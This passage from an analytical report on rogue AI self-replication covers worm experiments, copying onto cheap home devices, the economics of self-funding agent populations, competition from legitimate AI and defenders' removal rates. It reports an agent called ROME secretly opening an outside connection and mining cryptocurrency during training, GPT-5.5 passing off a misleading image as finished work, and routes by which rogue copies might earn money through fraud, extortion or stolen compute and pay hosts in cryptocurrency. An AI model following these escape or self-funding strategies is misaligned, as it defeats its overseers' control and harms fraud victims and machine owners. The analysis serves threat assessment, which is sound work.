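Most of the worm's copies were not complete agents. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a chip that could run the model, and a copy on any of the others was just scaffolding that sent its queries to a model on another machine. In the main runs, even those five didn't run the model themselves, because the researchers had only 30 chips for all their experiments and served every copy from a shared pool. In a separate test on machines with real chips, the worm installed the model, got it running and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or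 69 percent.

Combining that figure with the 44 percent chance of getting control gives about a 30 percent chance of a complete copy, including the model. This is close to Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent success rate in Palisade's test. The two set-ups differ too much for the agreement to mean much, but both results suggest that in mid-2026 a model running on a single chip could copy itself to easy targets in roughly one attempt in three.

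The 88 percent success rate for starting a copy also depended heavily on the researchers' help. On its own, the model kept making mistakes when it installed its software on unfamiliar machines, so Guan and colleagues wrote tools that packaged the worm, installed what it needed and launched it, and left the model to handle whatever went wrong. The rest of the scaffolding split an attack into eight phases, checked that the model had finished each one before it began the next, made it give up on approaches that had failed, and gave it hints suited to the situation.

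The researchers argue from this that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked knowledge, and that scaffolding can supply the knowledge while the model does the reasoning. If that's right, people can make an existing model considerably better at replicating without using any of the training compute that a cap would limit.

The network had no antivirus software or active monitoring, and the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation, which seems fair.

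### Copying to cheap home devices

All the tests so far assumed that a complete copy needs a data-centre chip. These chips are expensive, and their owners tend to monitor them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an agent could copy itself without such a chip. They work in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI. They looked at smart ovens, television boxes and other household devices that connect to the internet.

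Their experiments tested separate parts of the problem. In one, a model with 9 billion weights had to get itself running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types. In another, the researchers split one copy of a model with 26 billion weights across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

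That comes to about 34,000 tokens a day, which is very little for an agent. If each step of a break-in takes 500 tokens of reasoning and commands, a step would last about 21 minutes and a 100-step break-in about a day and a half, not counting the time the model needs to read each command's output. Zhou and Freeman themselves expect such a population to take days to double.

A smaller model runs faster but makes more mistakes. Saxton ran a model with a billion weights on the small computer that controls his house lights, and it wrote about 13 tokens a second. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. A version with 4 billion weights needed more memory than the computer had free. Saxton tried only six prompts in one evening, but anyone trying to fit a competent agent onto household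 hardware would face the same trade-off.

The copying took place on a sealed-off network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2 completed the full cycle of getting onto a device and spreading to the next. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. But every device had an open port that required no login, so the researchers call their result an upper bound on real-world success (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because it was too big for the devices it was spreading to.

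According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that nothing in the experiments had replicated itself, hacked anything or acted on its own initiative, and that the researchers had set up the tests to succeed. He has a point about replication and hacking. The model that ran on TV boxes didn't spread, and the model that spread didn't run on the devices. The port was also open, so there was little to hack. Zhou and Freeman concede, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

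The researchers' forecast remains in dispute. They say that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when doing them in sequence. They estimate that small models should match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The Dispute Index notes that the researchers call this a rough estimate.

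As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the forecast, and its deadline is a few weeks away. Palisade's Qwen results make the forecast believable, since a model with 35 billion weights became much better at hacking from one version to the next. But the forecast only concerns tests that Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) described as simplified, with some security steps removed. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on those tests would still have to get past a login on a real device and find enough devices to hold it.

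### How much help the agents had

In every test that involved a break-in, the researchers chose targets that the agent had a good chance of entering. Palisade and the Toronto team planted the flaws, and Anthropic left a port open. On a real network, an agent would waste much of its time on machines it can't get into. If only one machine in ten had a flaw the worm could exploit, its 37 percent chance of success per attempt would fall below 4 percent. But the flaws were of kinds that regularly turn up in real companies, and in the incidents of 2026, stronger models got into real systems that nobody had prepared for them. Of the results from these tests, the hacking results probably apply best to real networks.

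Most of the agents were also told to copy themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that Palisade's researchers instructed the models to reproduce and gave them the tools, and that the models did not decide to do so themselves. This makes the tests weaker evidence about a misaligned model escaping on its own initiative. It doesn't weaken them as evidence about someone deliberately releasing an open-weight agent, because that person can write the same prompt.

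Hardware was the biggest help the agents received. The researchers rented every machine in Palisade's international chain, and each had a chip powerful enough to run the model. Few computers on the internet have such a chip. Guan and colleagues reply that the kinds of chip they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years and are in many company networks, so a worm could steal the computing power it needs. An agent that can't do this has to rent a chip, and none of the agents in these tests had to earn any money.

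Nobody tried to remove the copies, either. A test that lasts a few hours, or even a week, with no one looking for the agent can't show how long a copy would survive once the machine's operator noticed a strange program using an expensive chip. When the researchers ended the experiment, the last copy in Palisade's chain, on the machine in India, was working normally and could have gone on to another target.

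## Whether copies could pay for themselves and multiply

Unless it runs on hacked machines, a rogue copy has to earn enough to rent its computers, and how fast the population grows depends on how much money each copy has left over.

### The growth formula

Suppose a copy earns r dollars an hour, costs c dollars an hour to run, and needs K dollars of seed money to start another copy. Each copy then has a surplus of r − c an hour, and a population that pools its money can start (r − c)/K new copies per existing copy every hour. Meanwhile, defenders shut down a share d of the copies every hour. The net growth rate is

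g = (r − c)/K − d

and, if g is positive, the population doubles every ln 2/g hours, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

In an invented example, a copy needs eight chips, rented at $2 an hour each, so c is $16. It earns $20 an hour, and the seed money for a new copy is one week's rent, or $2,688.

| Copies removed each day | Net growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | Doubles in 19 days |
| 2% | 1.6% | Doubles in 44 days |
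| 4% | −0.4% | Halves in about 160 days |

With a surplus of $4 an hour, a copy needs 28 days to save the seed money for a successor. If defenders remove 2 percent of copies a day, the average copy lasts 50 days and pays for nearly two successors. If they remove 4 percent, it lasts 25 days, just short of the time needed to pay for one.

If each copy kept its own savings, the population would double every 28 days, the time one copy takes to save the $2,688 needed to start another. Pooling can shorten this to 19 days, because a new copy starts whenever the whole population has $2,688 to spare and immediately begins adding to the pool.

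When the seed money is a week's rent, the daily growth rate before removals simplifies to (r/c − 1)/7, so only the ratio of income to cost matters. If each copy earns 10 percent more than it costs, the population doubles in about seven weeks, and if each earns twice what it costs, the population doubles in about five days. A population with a thin margin is therefore easy to stop. At 10 percent, removing 1.5 percent of copies a day is enough to shrink it.

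The formula overstates the agents' income because it assumes that a new copy earns at its full rate from the first hour, and that the thousandth copy finds work that pays as well as the first copy's, even though competitors would push prices down.

### What a copy costs to run

A rental price of $2 an hour per H100 is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $2.95 on 28 November. At that price, eight H100s cost $23.60 an hour, so the copy in the example, which earns $20 an hour, would lose $3.60 an hour. If it started with a week's rent in reserve ($3,965), it would run out of money after about 46 days without starting another copy. It would have to earn $29.50 an hour to get back to 3.6 percent growth a day.

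According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An agent that earns enough to cover its costs may therefore stop doing so when compute prices rise. An agent with a 25 percent margin could go broke within a year even if it did its job as well as before.

Larger models may need chips with more memory, which cost more. At the November prices, eight H200s would cost about $55 an hour. A small model is much cheaper to run. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's chain, fits on a single chip, and an H100 costs about $71 a day, or just under $500 a week. But a small model is also likely to earn less.

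Rogue agents with the money to rent chips may still not find any available. SemiAnalysis reported that every type of on-demand rental chip was sold out in early 2026, and that customers who had chips wouldn't give them up. Older chips were somewhat easier to get. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that customers were renting 90 percent of the listed on-demand A100 capacity in September 2026, up from 74 percent in March. A rogue population with plenty of money could therefore still grow slowly.

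An hourly price can also overstate the cost of running a copy, because one server can work on many requests at once. Ornn calculated that running two open-weight models on rented chips costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always fully used. In its more realistic case, the range was $0.29 to $0.98. A rogue agent would get costs that low only if it had enough work to fill the server.

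### Legitimate work

#### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do real freelance projects, including architecture, video editing, data analysis and web apps. An agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

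The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result by the middle of 2026 was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent in the same comparison.

These scores allow a rough estimate of income. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index's 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. If clients pay in full for successful work and nothing otherwise, an agent's expected income per attempt is $600 times its success rate. The Center for AI Safety limited how much each agent could spend per project.

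| Model | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

Most attempts cost less than the limit, so some of these agents may have covered their costs, but none had much of a profit margin. Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3 percent gives it an expected income of about $248 per attempt, which would leave nearly $100 even if every attempt cost $150. On this crude measure, the best models went from roughly breaking even to making a clear profit within a few months.

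The estimate leaves out how freelancers get hired. An agent that fails 59 percent of its clients will collect bad reviews and refund demands, and a freelance platform may close its account. It would do better to submit only its good work, but agents are poor at telling which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that inspected the files as a client would. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. It also accepted more than twice as many of Opus 4.8's projects as the humans did.

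Specialising would help more. The index covers a wide mix of work, and agents finish some jobs in minutes that take a person hours, especially in coding and digital art. An agent that took only those jobs could succeed far more often than its average suggests. It could also cheat. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. A client who only looked at the picture might have paid.

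The models at the top of the index are also closed, so a rogue agent could run them itself only with stolen weights. If it bought access from the developer, it could be cut off, and it would pay far more than the cost of the computing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, more than a hundred times the cost Ornn calculated for the two much weaker open-weight models on fully busy chips.

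That gap means a weak open-weight model might still make money. If it succeeded on one $600 project in a hundred, it would average $6 per attempt, enough to buy about 17 million output tokens at $0.35 per million. An agent would probably have more trouble finding a hundred clients willing to try it than getting the computing for a hundred attempts, so a lack of customers and reputation would limit its growth well before the price of chips did.

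#### Ordinary jobs and small businesses

A copy with a steady job would not have to keep finding clients, but its work would have to be reliable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

Running a business is harder to measure, and the best-known attempts are from 2025. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Over about a month it lost roughly a fifth of its $1,000 starting capital, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it paid and giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. In a second phase, newer models mostly stopped losing money.

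Journalists at The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in December 2025. They talked it into giving away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Models have improved a lot since then, but a rogue agent dealing with customers like these would have no owner to refill its account and couldn't sue anyone who refused to pay.

### Fraud and extortion

Crime can make money without satisfying customers. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 counted $16.6 billion in losses, a third more than the year before. Investment fraud accounted for about $6.6 billion of the total. The report covers only what victims told the FBI, so worldwide losses are certainly higher.

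Even so, the size of the market limits how many copies fraud could support. An agent on eight H100s costs about $207,000 a year at the November price. If rogue agents took one percent of the losses in the FBI's report, they could pay for about 800 such copies, or about 6,400 that each need one H100. The full $16.6 billion in losses would pay for around 80,000 of the eight-H100 copies. Fraud could therefore support enough copies to be a serious nuisance, but the millions that Kinniment and colleagues discuss would need much cheaper computing or other income.

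Agents already have some of the skills they would need to pay for themselves. In a 2024 study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails to volunteers, and 54 percent clicked the link. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while an ordinary spam email got 12 percent. But clicking a link falls far short of sending money, and the study had only about a hundred participants.

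Extortion brings in larger sums. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had demanded more than $500,000 from some of them. One payment of that size would provide the seed money for about 126 copies at $3,965 each. The growth formula assumes a steady income, so it doesn't account for jumps like this. However, a person was directing the attacks, and Anthropic was able to ban the accounts.

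Other crimes pay too slowly. Investment scammers often spend weeks or months gaining a victim's trust, and a copy would have to pay rent throughout. If a new copy had to wait eight weeks for its first income, the seed money for an eight-chip copy would be about $32,000 instead of $3,965. At an income of $29.50 an hour, the population would then take about five months to double, even if defenders removed no copies.

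An AI agent that makes money from crime also has to be able to spend it. Banks, card companies and large cloud providers ask customers to prove who they are, and Black and colleagues found in 2025 that models had trouble passing these checks. In 2026, Mythos 5 failed to raise the money for a phone number, but this is only weak evidence that it couldn't have run a criminal business, since it wasn't trying to.

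Cryptocurrency removes part of the obstacle, because anyone can create a wallet with a few lines of code and no identity document, and some smaller hosts accept it directly. An agent that paid its host this way would not have to convert its takings into dollars, a step for which human criminals usually need launderers and borrowed bank accounts. But most transfers are public, exchanges check their customers, and the companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, so an agent could find it easier to steal money than to keep spending it at hosts with good chips.

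### Stolen computing

An agent that runs on hacked machines can multiply without earning any of this income. The machines' owners pay for the chips and electricity, so c falls to almost nothing. K does too, because making a new copy takes only the work of breaking into another machine.

Growth depends instead on how quickly each copy finds machines it can use. If b is the number of new working copies that each copy starts per day, and d is now the share of copies removed per day, the growth rate is b − d. b is the number of machines a copy attacks per day, times the share that are vulnerable and powerful enough to run a copy, times the chance that attacking such a machine produces a working copy. That chance was about 30 percent for the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

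How fast the agents multiply depends heavily on the share of machines that are suitable. In another invented example, a copy attacks 100 machines a day and one in 1,000 is suitable. Each copy then starts 0.03 new copies a day, and with no removals the population doubles in 23 days. If only one machine in 10,000 is suitable, doubling takes more than seven months. The share would also fall as the agents used up the easy targets, much as the worm's growth slowed within its network of 33 machines. Household devices like those Zhou and Freeman studied would raise the share, because they are far more common than data-centre chips, but copies running on them would be very slow.

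Thieves can also steal computing by using someone else's cloud account. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, described criminals doing this in 2024 to get access to hosted AI models, and calculated that a victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day. A rogue agent could quickly get access to a much better model this way than it could run itself, but the account's owner would eventually see the bill, and the model's developer could block the account at any time.

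#### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Hijacked chips can also earn money, and at least one agent seems to have used them this way without anyone telling it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-linked research team, describes training an agent called ROME to carry out long tasks on a computer. When the cloud firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, the team first suspected a break-in or a configuration error, then found that the alerts coincided with the agent's own commands. ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the chips to mining cryptocurrency, though its instructions mentioned neither.

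The team described this as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The team didn't report any earnings, and its account is so short that it's hard to tell what the agent was trying to achieve. Nothing indicates that ROME was trying to buy its own server. It ran on the team's machines throughout, and the team could stop the training run at any time. Even so, the case is more relevant to replication than most of the 2026 break-ins, because the agent turned computing power into something it could in principle have spent.

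An agent that rented chips to mine cryptocurrency would generally lose money. Since Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, a graphics chip has generally earned much less from mining than it costs to rent. Mining makes sense only on stolen chips, and even then the thief earns much less than the stolen computing is worth. Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one criminal group made about $1 for every $53 that its mining added to victims' bills. Rogue agents with access to good chips would usually gain more by using them to run more copies of themselves.

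### Agents set up to pay for themselves

Some people have deliberately built agents that have to cover their own running costs. The researcher Andy Ayrey created an early example, Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and it later held cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars on paper after its posts helped make a joke token popular. The money came from a gift and speculation in the token, and Ayrey controlled the account and the wallet.

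Spore.fun, which launched at the end of 2024 and ran into 2025, tried to use crypto speculation to fund the reproduction of AI agents. Hu and Rong's *Spore in the Wild* (2025) describes how each agent issued its own token and used income from trading in it to pay for its server. An agent that raised enough could create offspring with altered instructions, and one that ran out of money was supposed to die. The agents ran in secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that even the machine's operator can't see into. This was meant to stop people from taking an agent's money, but the host could still turn off the machine.

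Income from token sales probably wouldn't scale. People buy an agent's token because the agent is new and amusing, and it would be neither if there were thousands like it. A rogue agent would also have to advertise itself to attract buyers, which would make it harder to avoid attention.

Automaton, open-source software that the start-up Conway Research released in February 2026, is closer to the agent in the growth formula. It gives an agent a crypto wallet, from which the agent pays for its server and each use of a model. The agent has to find work or start a business to refill the wallet, and it stops if the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can put money into a new wallet and start a child agent.

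Reliable accounts of what these agents have earned from paying customers are scarce, and a few successes wouldn't reveal much unless we also knew how many agents ran out of money. In the usual set-up, several parties can also shut an agent down. Conway supplies the servers, and other companies normally host the models and can refuse to serve the agent. An owner could remove these controls by moving the agent to an open-weight model on a host that accepts cryptocurrency and then discarding the password. The agent would then be rogue, and would have to earn its rent using a weaker model than before.

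## Whether legitimate AI would outcompete rogue agents

A rogue agent that earned money to pay for its own computing would compete with companies that run AI legally, often using the same model or a better one. AI safety researchers have debated since at least 2024 whether it could compete successfully. Sceptics argue that competition would leave it too little profit to pay for more copies of itself, and that the leading laboratories' AI would improve so much faster that rogue agents would become insignificant.

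### The price argument

If an open-weight model becomes good enough to earn more than its computing costs, any company can download it, run it for profit and rent more chips to run more copies. Companies that do this will undercut one another's prices and bid up the cost of chips until running another copy brings in very little profit. They can also start earlier than rogue agents, because their staff can do whatever the model can't, such as opening a bank account.

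In a comment on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* (2026), a forum post about agents that fund themselves, one reader argues that competition from legitimate AI would eliminate independent agents. Companies already have customers and get computing, storage and electricity more cheaply at scale, so any of them could add an AI worker for less than a lone agent spends to keep running. Unlike a company, a rogue agent may also have to pay extra to a host that asks no questions, lose part of its income moving money around, and start again whenever a host closes its account.

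In the growth formula, competition lowers r, a copy's hourly income, or raises c, its hourly cost. The table applies this to the copy that rents eight H100s at the November price, earns 25 percent more than it spends, and needs a week's rent to start another copy. It shows what happens if competition cuts the copy's income to 5 percent above a company's costs, if the copy's costs are 10 percent higher than a company's, or both. It leaves out removals by defenders.

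| Situation | Income per hour | Cost per hour | Growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition, no extra costs | $29.50 | $23.60 | 3.6% | Doubles in 19 days |
| Extra costs only | $29.50 | $25.96 | 1.9% | Doubles in 36 days |
| Competition only | $24.78 | $23.60 | 0.7% | Doubles in 97 days |
| Both | $24.78 | $25.96 | None | Uses up a week's rent in reserve after 154 days |

With both, a company still makes a little money on every copy, while the rogue agent loses $1.18 an hour. If they run the same model and charge the same price, the rogue agent makes money only if its costs exceed the company's by a smaller percentage than the company's markup. So the argument depends on how far competition has reduced those markups.

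### How thin the margins are

Profit margins are wide at the top of the market. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, estimates that Anthropic's margin rose from 40 percent in 2025 to probably more than 80 percent on running Claude Fable. At an 80 percent margin, customers pay five times what the computing costs. A weaker model that could do the same job could use four times as much computing and still undercut that price.

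Margins are probably much thinner on open-weight models, because companies that host the same weights compete mainly on price and speed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. It also describes a fear that open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading companies' margins. If that happened, the price argument would apply to the whole market.

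However, many clients pay for finished work rather than tokens, and the price of that work can stay high long after computing gets cheap. An agent that could finish a $600 freelance project for a few dollars' worth of computing would keep nearly the whole fee until enough competitors offered the same service for less. In a trade where clients are slow to switch, that could take years. Companies can profit from the same delay and are much better placed to win the clients, but a small amount of leftover work would be enough to support a few rogue agents.

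### Crime and stolen machines

Another reader of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* points out that law-abiding businesses would leave criminal opportunities such as ransom and fraud untouched. The reader who made the price argument expects cartels and hostile intelligence agencies to take them instead, and to have the same advantages over a lone agent that legitimate companies have, but on a smaller scale.

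Human criminals would also compete with rogue agents, but less strongly than companies would. A gang also has to hide, launder money and replace lost servers, so these extra costs wouldn't put a rogue agent at much of a disadvantage. The gang has people who can open accounts and collect cash, but they want to spend the proceeds, while rogue agents could put everything into more copies. If both earned 25 percent more than their costs and the gang's members kept half the surplus, the gang's copies would double in 39 days and the rogue copies in 19. Both would eventually run short of victims, and rogue agents would have to share the takings with existing criminals.

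The price argument is even weaker for agents on hacked machines, because cheap AI services can't bankrupt an agent that pays no rent. Such an agent would still have to compete for machines with human thieves and other rogue copies.

Owners would also watch their chips more closely as the chips became more valuable, and few would leave an H100 unmonitored at ten times November's price. Rogue agents would then mostly have access to computers that nobody bothers to rent out, such as office machines with a decent graphics card, which can run only small models.

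### If computing gets much more expensive

Dwarkesh Patel expects the price of computing to rise as AI improves, because the same chip can earn more when it runs a better model. He calculates that if one H100 could run a model as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That's about $29 an hour, 15 times the price when he wrote in July 2026 and nearly ten times the price in November. Spot prices, which customers pay when they rent without a long contract, had already risen by more than 40 percent since February.

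Supply would have trouble keeping up with demand. Epoch AI estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain.

A copy that earns $29.50 an hour on eight H100s breaks even at $3.69 per chip-hour, only 25 percent above November's price of $2.95. But in Patel's scenario chips get expensive because AI work has become more valuable, so a rogue agent's income could rise too. Whether it rose enough would depend on the agent's model. Suppose the best model finishes a job in one chip-hour and a weaker model needs three. Using the weaker model adds $5.90 to the cost of the job at November's price, but $40 at $20 a chip-hour. Customers would rather pay extra for the better model, and a rogue agent running the weaker one would have trouble covering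 its rent.

Small agents currently have one advantage over the leading laboratories, which need large, secure blocks of chips that cost more per chip than the spot market. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Patel estimates is roughly twice the spot price. An agent that needs only eight chips might therefore pay less per chip than some of its biggest competitors, contrary to the assumption behind the price argument.

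The forecast could also be wrong. Patel himself compares it to the biologist Paul Ehrlich's losing bet that the prices of several metals would rise in the 1980s, though he thinks the supply of computing is much less flexible than that of metals. Epoch AI expects small models to match today's best ones before long, so a rogue agent could respond to high prices by using fewer chips.

### The falling-behind argument

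Even if rogue agents could earn enough to pay for their computing power, they would face competitors that keep getting better. To stay competitive, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models, with far less computing power and while hiding from everyone who wants to shut them down.

Legitimate AI companies would have far more computing power than rogue agents. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. A rogue population could rent 6,400 H100s with 1 percent of the fraud losses reported to the FBI. Google's deal with SpaceX alone covers 17 times as many chips, and they are newer and faster.

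If all 6,400 chips were in one data centre and running at half speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 36 days. A laboratory with 100,000 of the same chips could do it in a little over two days. The rogue population's chips would more likely be scattered across many hosts with slow connections between them, and the agents couldn't use them to earn the rent while training. The laboratories' computing power roughly triples each year, by Dwarkesh Patel's figures, so a rogue population would have to double its chips every seven or eight months to keep the same share of computing power.

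Rogue agents could improve without training anything. In the discussion under *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* (2026), a post about the worm that Guan and colleagues built, one reader suggests that a swarm could try many versions of its scaffolding, prompts and shared tools without changing the model's weights. Versions that spread well would leave more copies, much as in natural selection. This is plausible, since better scaffolding made a large difference to that worm. But companies and open-source programmers also work on scaffolding, and they don't have to hide, so this kind of improvement probably wouldn't let rogue agents catch up.

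#### New models that other people train

A larger problem with the argument that rogue agents would fall behind is that companies give away some of the new models they train. A rogue agent could download the latest open-weight model, run it with the agent's instructions and notes, and shut down the old model. It would then stay a few months behind the best closed models instead of falling further behind.

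The estimated lag of open-weight models behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

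Some of these figures may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private results are probably closer to how the models would do on unfamiliar work.

For an agent that runs on hacked machines, the most important lag between open-weight and closed models is in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates this lag at six to seven months. AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 did about equally well on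 three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one.

Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's earlier test, came out in June. By November, anyone could download a model that performs about as well on AISI's hacking tests.

However, a rogue agent might not be able to run the best open-weight model. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked as the most capable in May, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes even when compressed. Eight H100s have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits but leaves little room for anything else. An agent with only one chip has to use a much smaller model, so it is further behind than the published figures suggest.

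If companies stopped publishing new models, rogue agents that depended on those releases would have to steal newer models or keep using the last one they had.

### Surviving with a weaker model

A rogue agent can break into a badly run network without having the best model, because it only has to beat the defences it meets and it can choose its targets. But defenders can use AI too. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) expects the internet to become something like an ecosystem of attacking and defending agents, with some of the attackers outside human control. He writes that people may need to release defensive agents to act as white blood cells.

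Defenders with access to the best closed models have a head start of roughly four to seven months in hacking ability. An organisation that spends those months finding and fixing its own security flaws will have closed the easy ways in before rogue agents can run an equally good model, but one that takes a year to install a patch won't benefit. A reader of *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* guesses that a worm using only known attacks could breach about half of US organisations. The reader gives no data, but even if the true share were about 5%, a rogue agent could still break into many organisations.

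Competition is therefore a much better argument against a large or influential rogue population than against a small one. Companies can outbid rogue agents for chips, undersell them and do far more research, so it is hard for rogue agents to gain a significant share of the world's computing power or develop models that nobody else has. A few hundred copies could survive on much less. Running three hundred eight-chip copies would cost about $62 million a year, less than half a percent of the fraud losses reported to the FBI for 2024. Another reader of the same post puts the chance of self-replicating AI worms appearing in the wild by the end of 2027 at 80 percent, but considers the risk from them negligible compared with the risk from the leading laboratories' own research.

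### What a slowdown would change

Both arguments assume that legitimate AI keeps growing and improving, but some of the people who build it would like the option of slowing it down. Clark describes a 2026 statement in which about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies, including chief scientists at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

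A training-compute cap would weaken the argument that rogue agents would fall behind. It would limit both the open-weight models that rogue agents could download and the best closed models. Once the closed models reached the cap, open-weight developers could catch up, perhaps within a year if the recent lag is a guide. A rogue agent could then run a model about as good as any defender's, although defenders would still have far more copies and chips.

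If the cap lasted for years, the rogue agents' own research would start to matter, because they would have no reason to obey the cap. A rogue population with 6,400 H100s in one place could pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest of the proposed ceilings, in under four days. Even if its chips were scattered and the run took much longer, it might train a model that law-abiding companies were not allowed to train.

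The price argument would hold up better, because companies could keep running the models they already had. The leading companies would gradually lose the quality advantage that supports their high margins, so prices might fall closer to the cost of computing. Some chips would probably move from training to serving customers. Dwarkesh Patel thinks serving customers already takes about half of OpenAI's spending on computing, if not more, which still leaves a lot that could move. Cheaper chips would lower a rogue agent's costs, but the extra competition would also lower its income. A slowdown that also restricted running capable models would help rogue agents more, since customers who couldn't get the work done legally might pay well for it.

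A government that could enforce a cap would have some of the powers it would need to fight rogue agents. It would know where most large clusters were and could make chip sellers and cloud companies check their customers. This would make it much harder for a rogue population to gather thousands of chips for a training run. Stopping the agents from running at all would be harder than enforcing the cap on companies, because a rogue copy needs only one server, while a leading laboratory has a known address, a building full of chips and employees who might report a violation.

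## Whether rogue agents could be detected and shut down

Defenders can shrink a population of rogue agents without finding every copy, as long as copies start fewer than one successor each, on average, before they are shut down. Whether defenders can manage this depends on how long a copy runs before somebody notices it and how quickly that person can get it switched off.

Ordinary break-ins give a rough idea of how quickly defenders could detect rogue agents. Air and colleagues cite an estimate from the security firm Mandiant that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. If defenders removed half of all rogue copies within 10 days, the removal rate would be about 7 percent a day. That would shrink both populations in the earlier examples. The copies that rented eight chips at $2 an hour each grew by 3.6 percent a day, and the copies that found one suitable machine in every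 1,000 they attacked grew by 3 percent.

The 10-day figure makes defenders look better than they are, though, because it leaves out intruders nobody found. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rented copies are at hosts where defenders remove 7 percent a day, the other 100 are at hosts where nobody looks, and each new copy runs at the same kind of host as the copy that made it. The total falls to about 620 in a month. A month later it is back to about 970, and nearly nine in ten copies are at hosts where nobody looks. Improving the best defences would barely affect this population, so the removal rate in the worst-defended places matters more than the average.

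### Points of control

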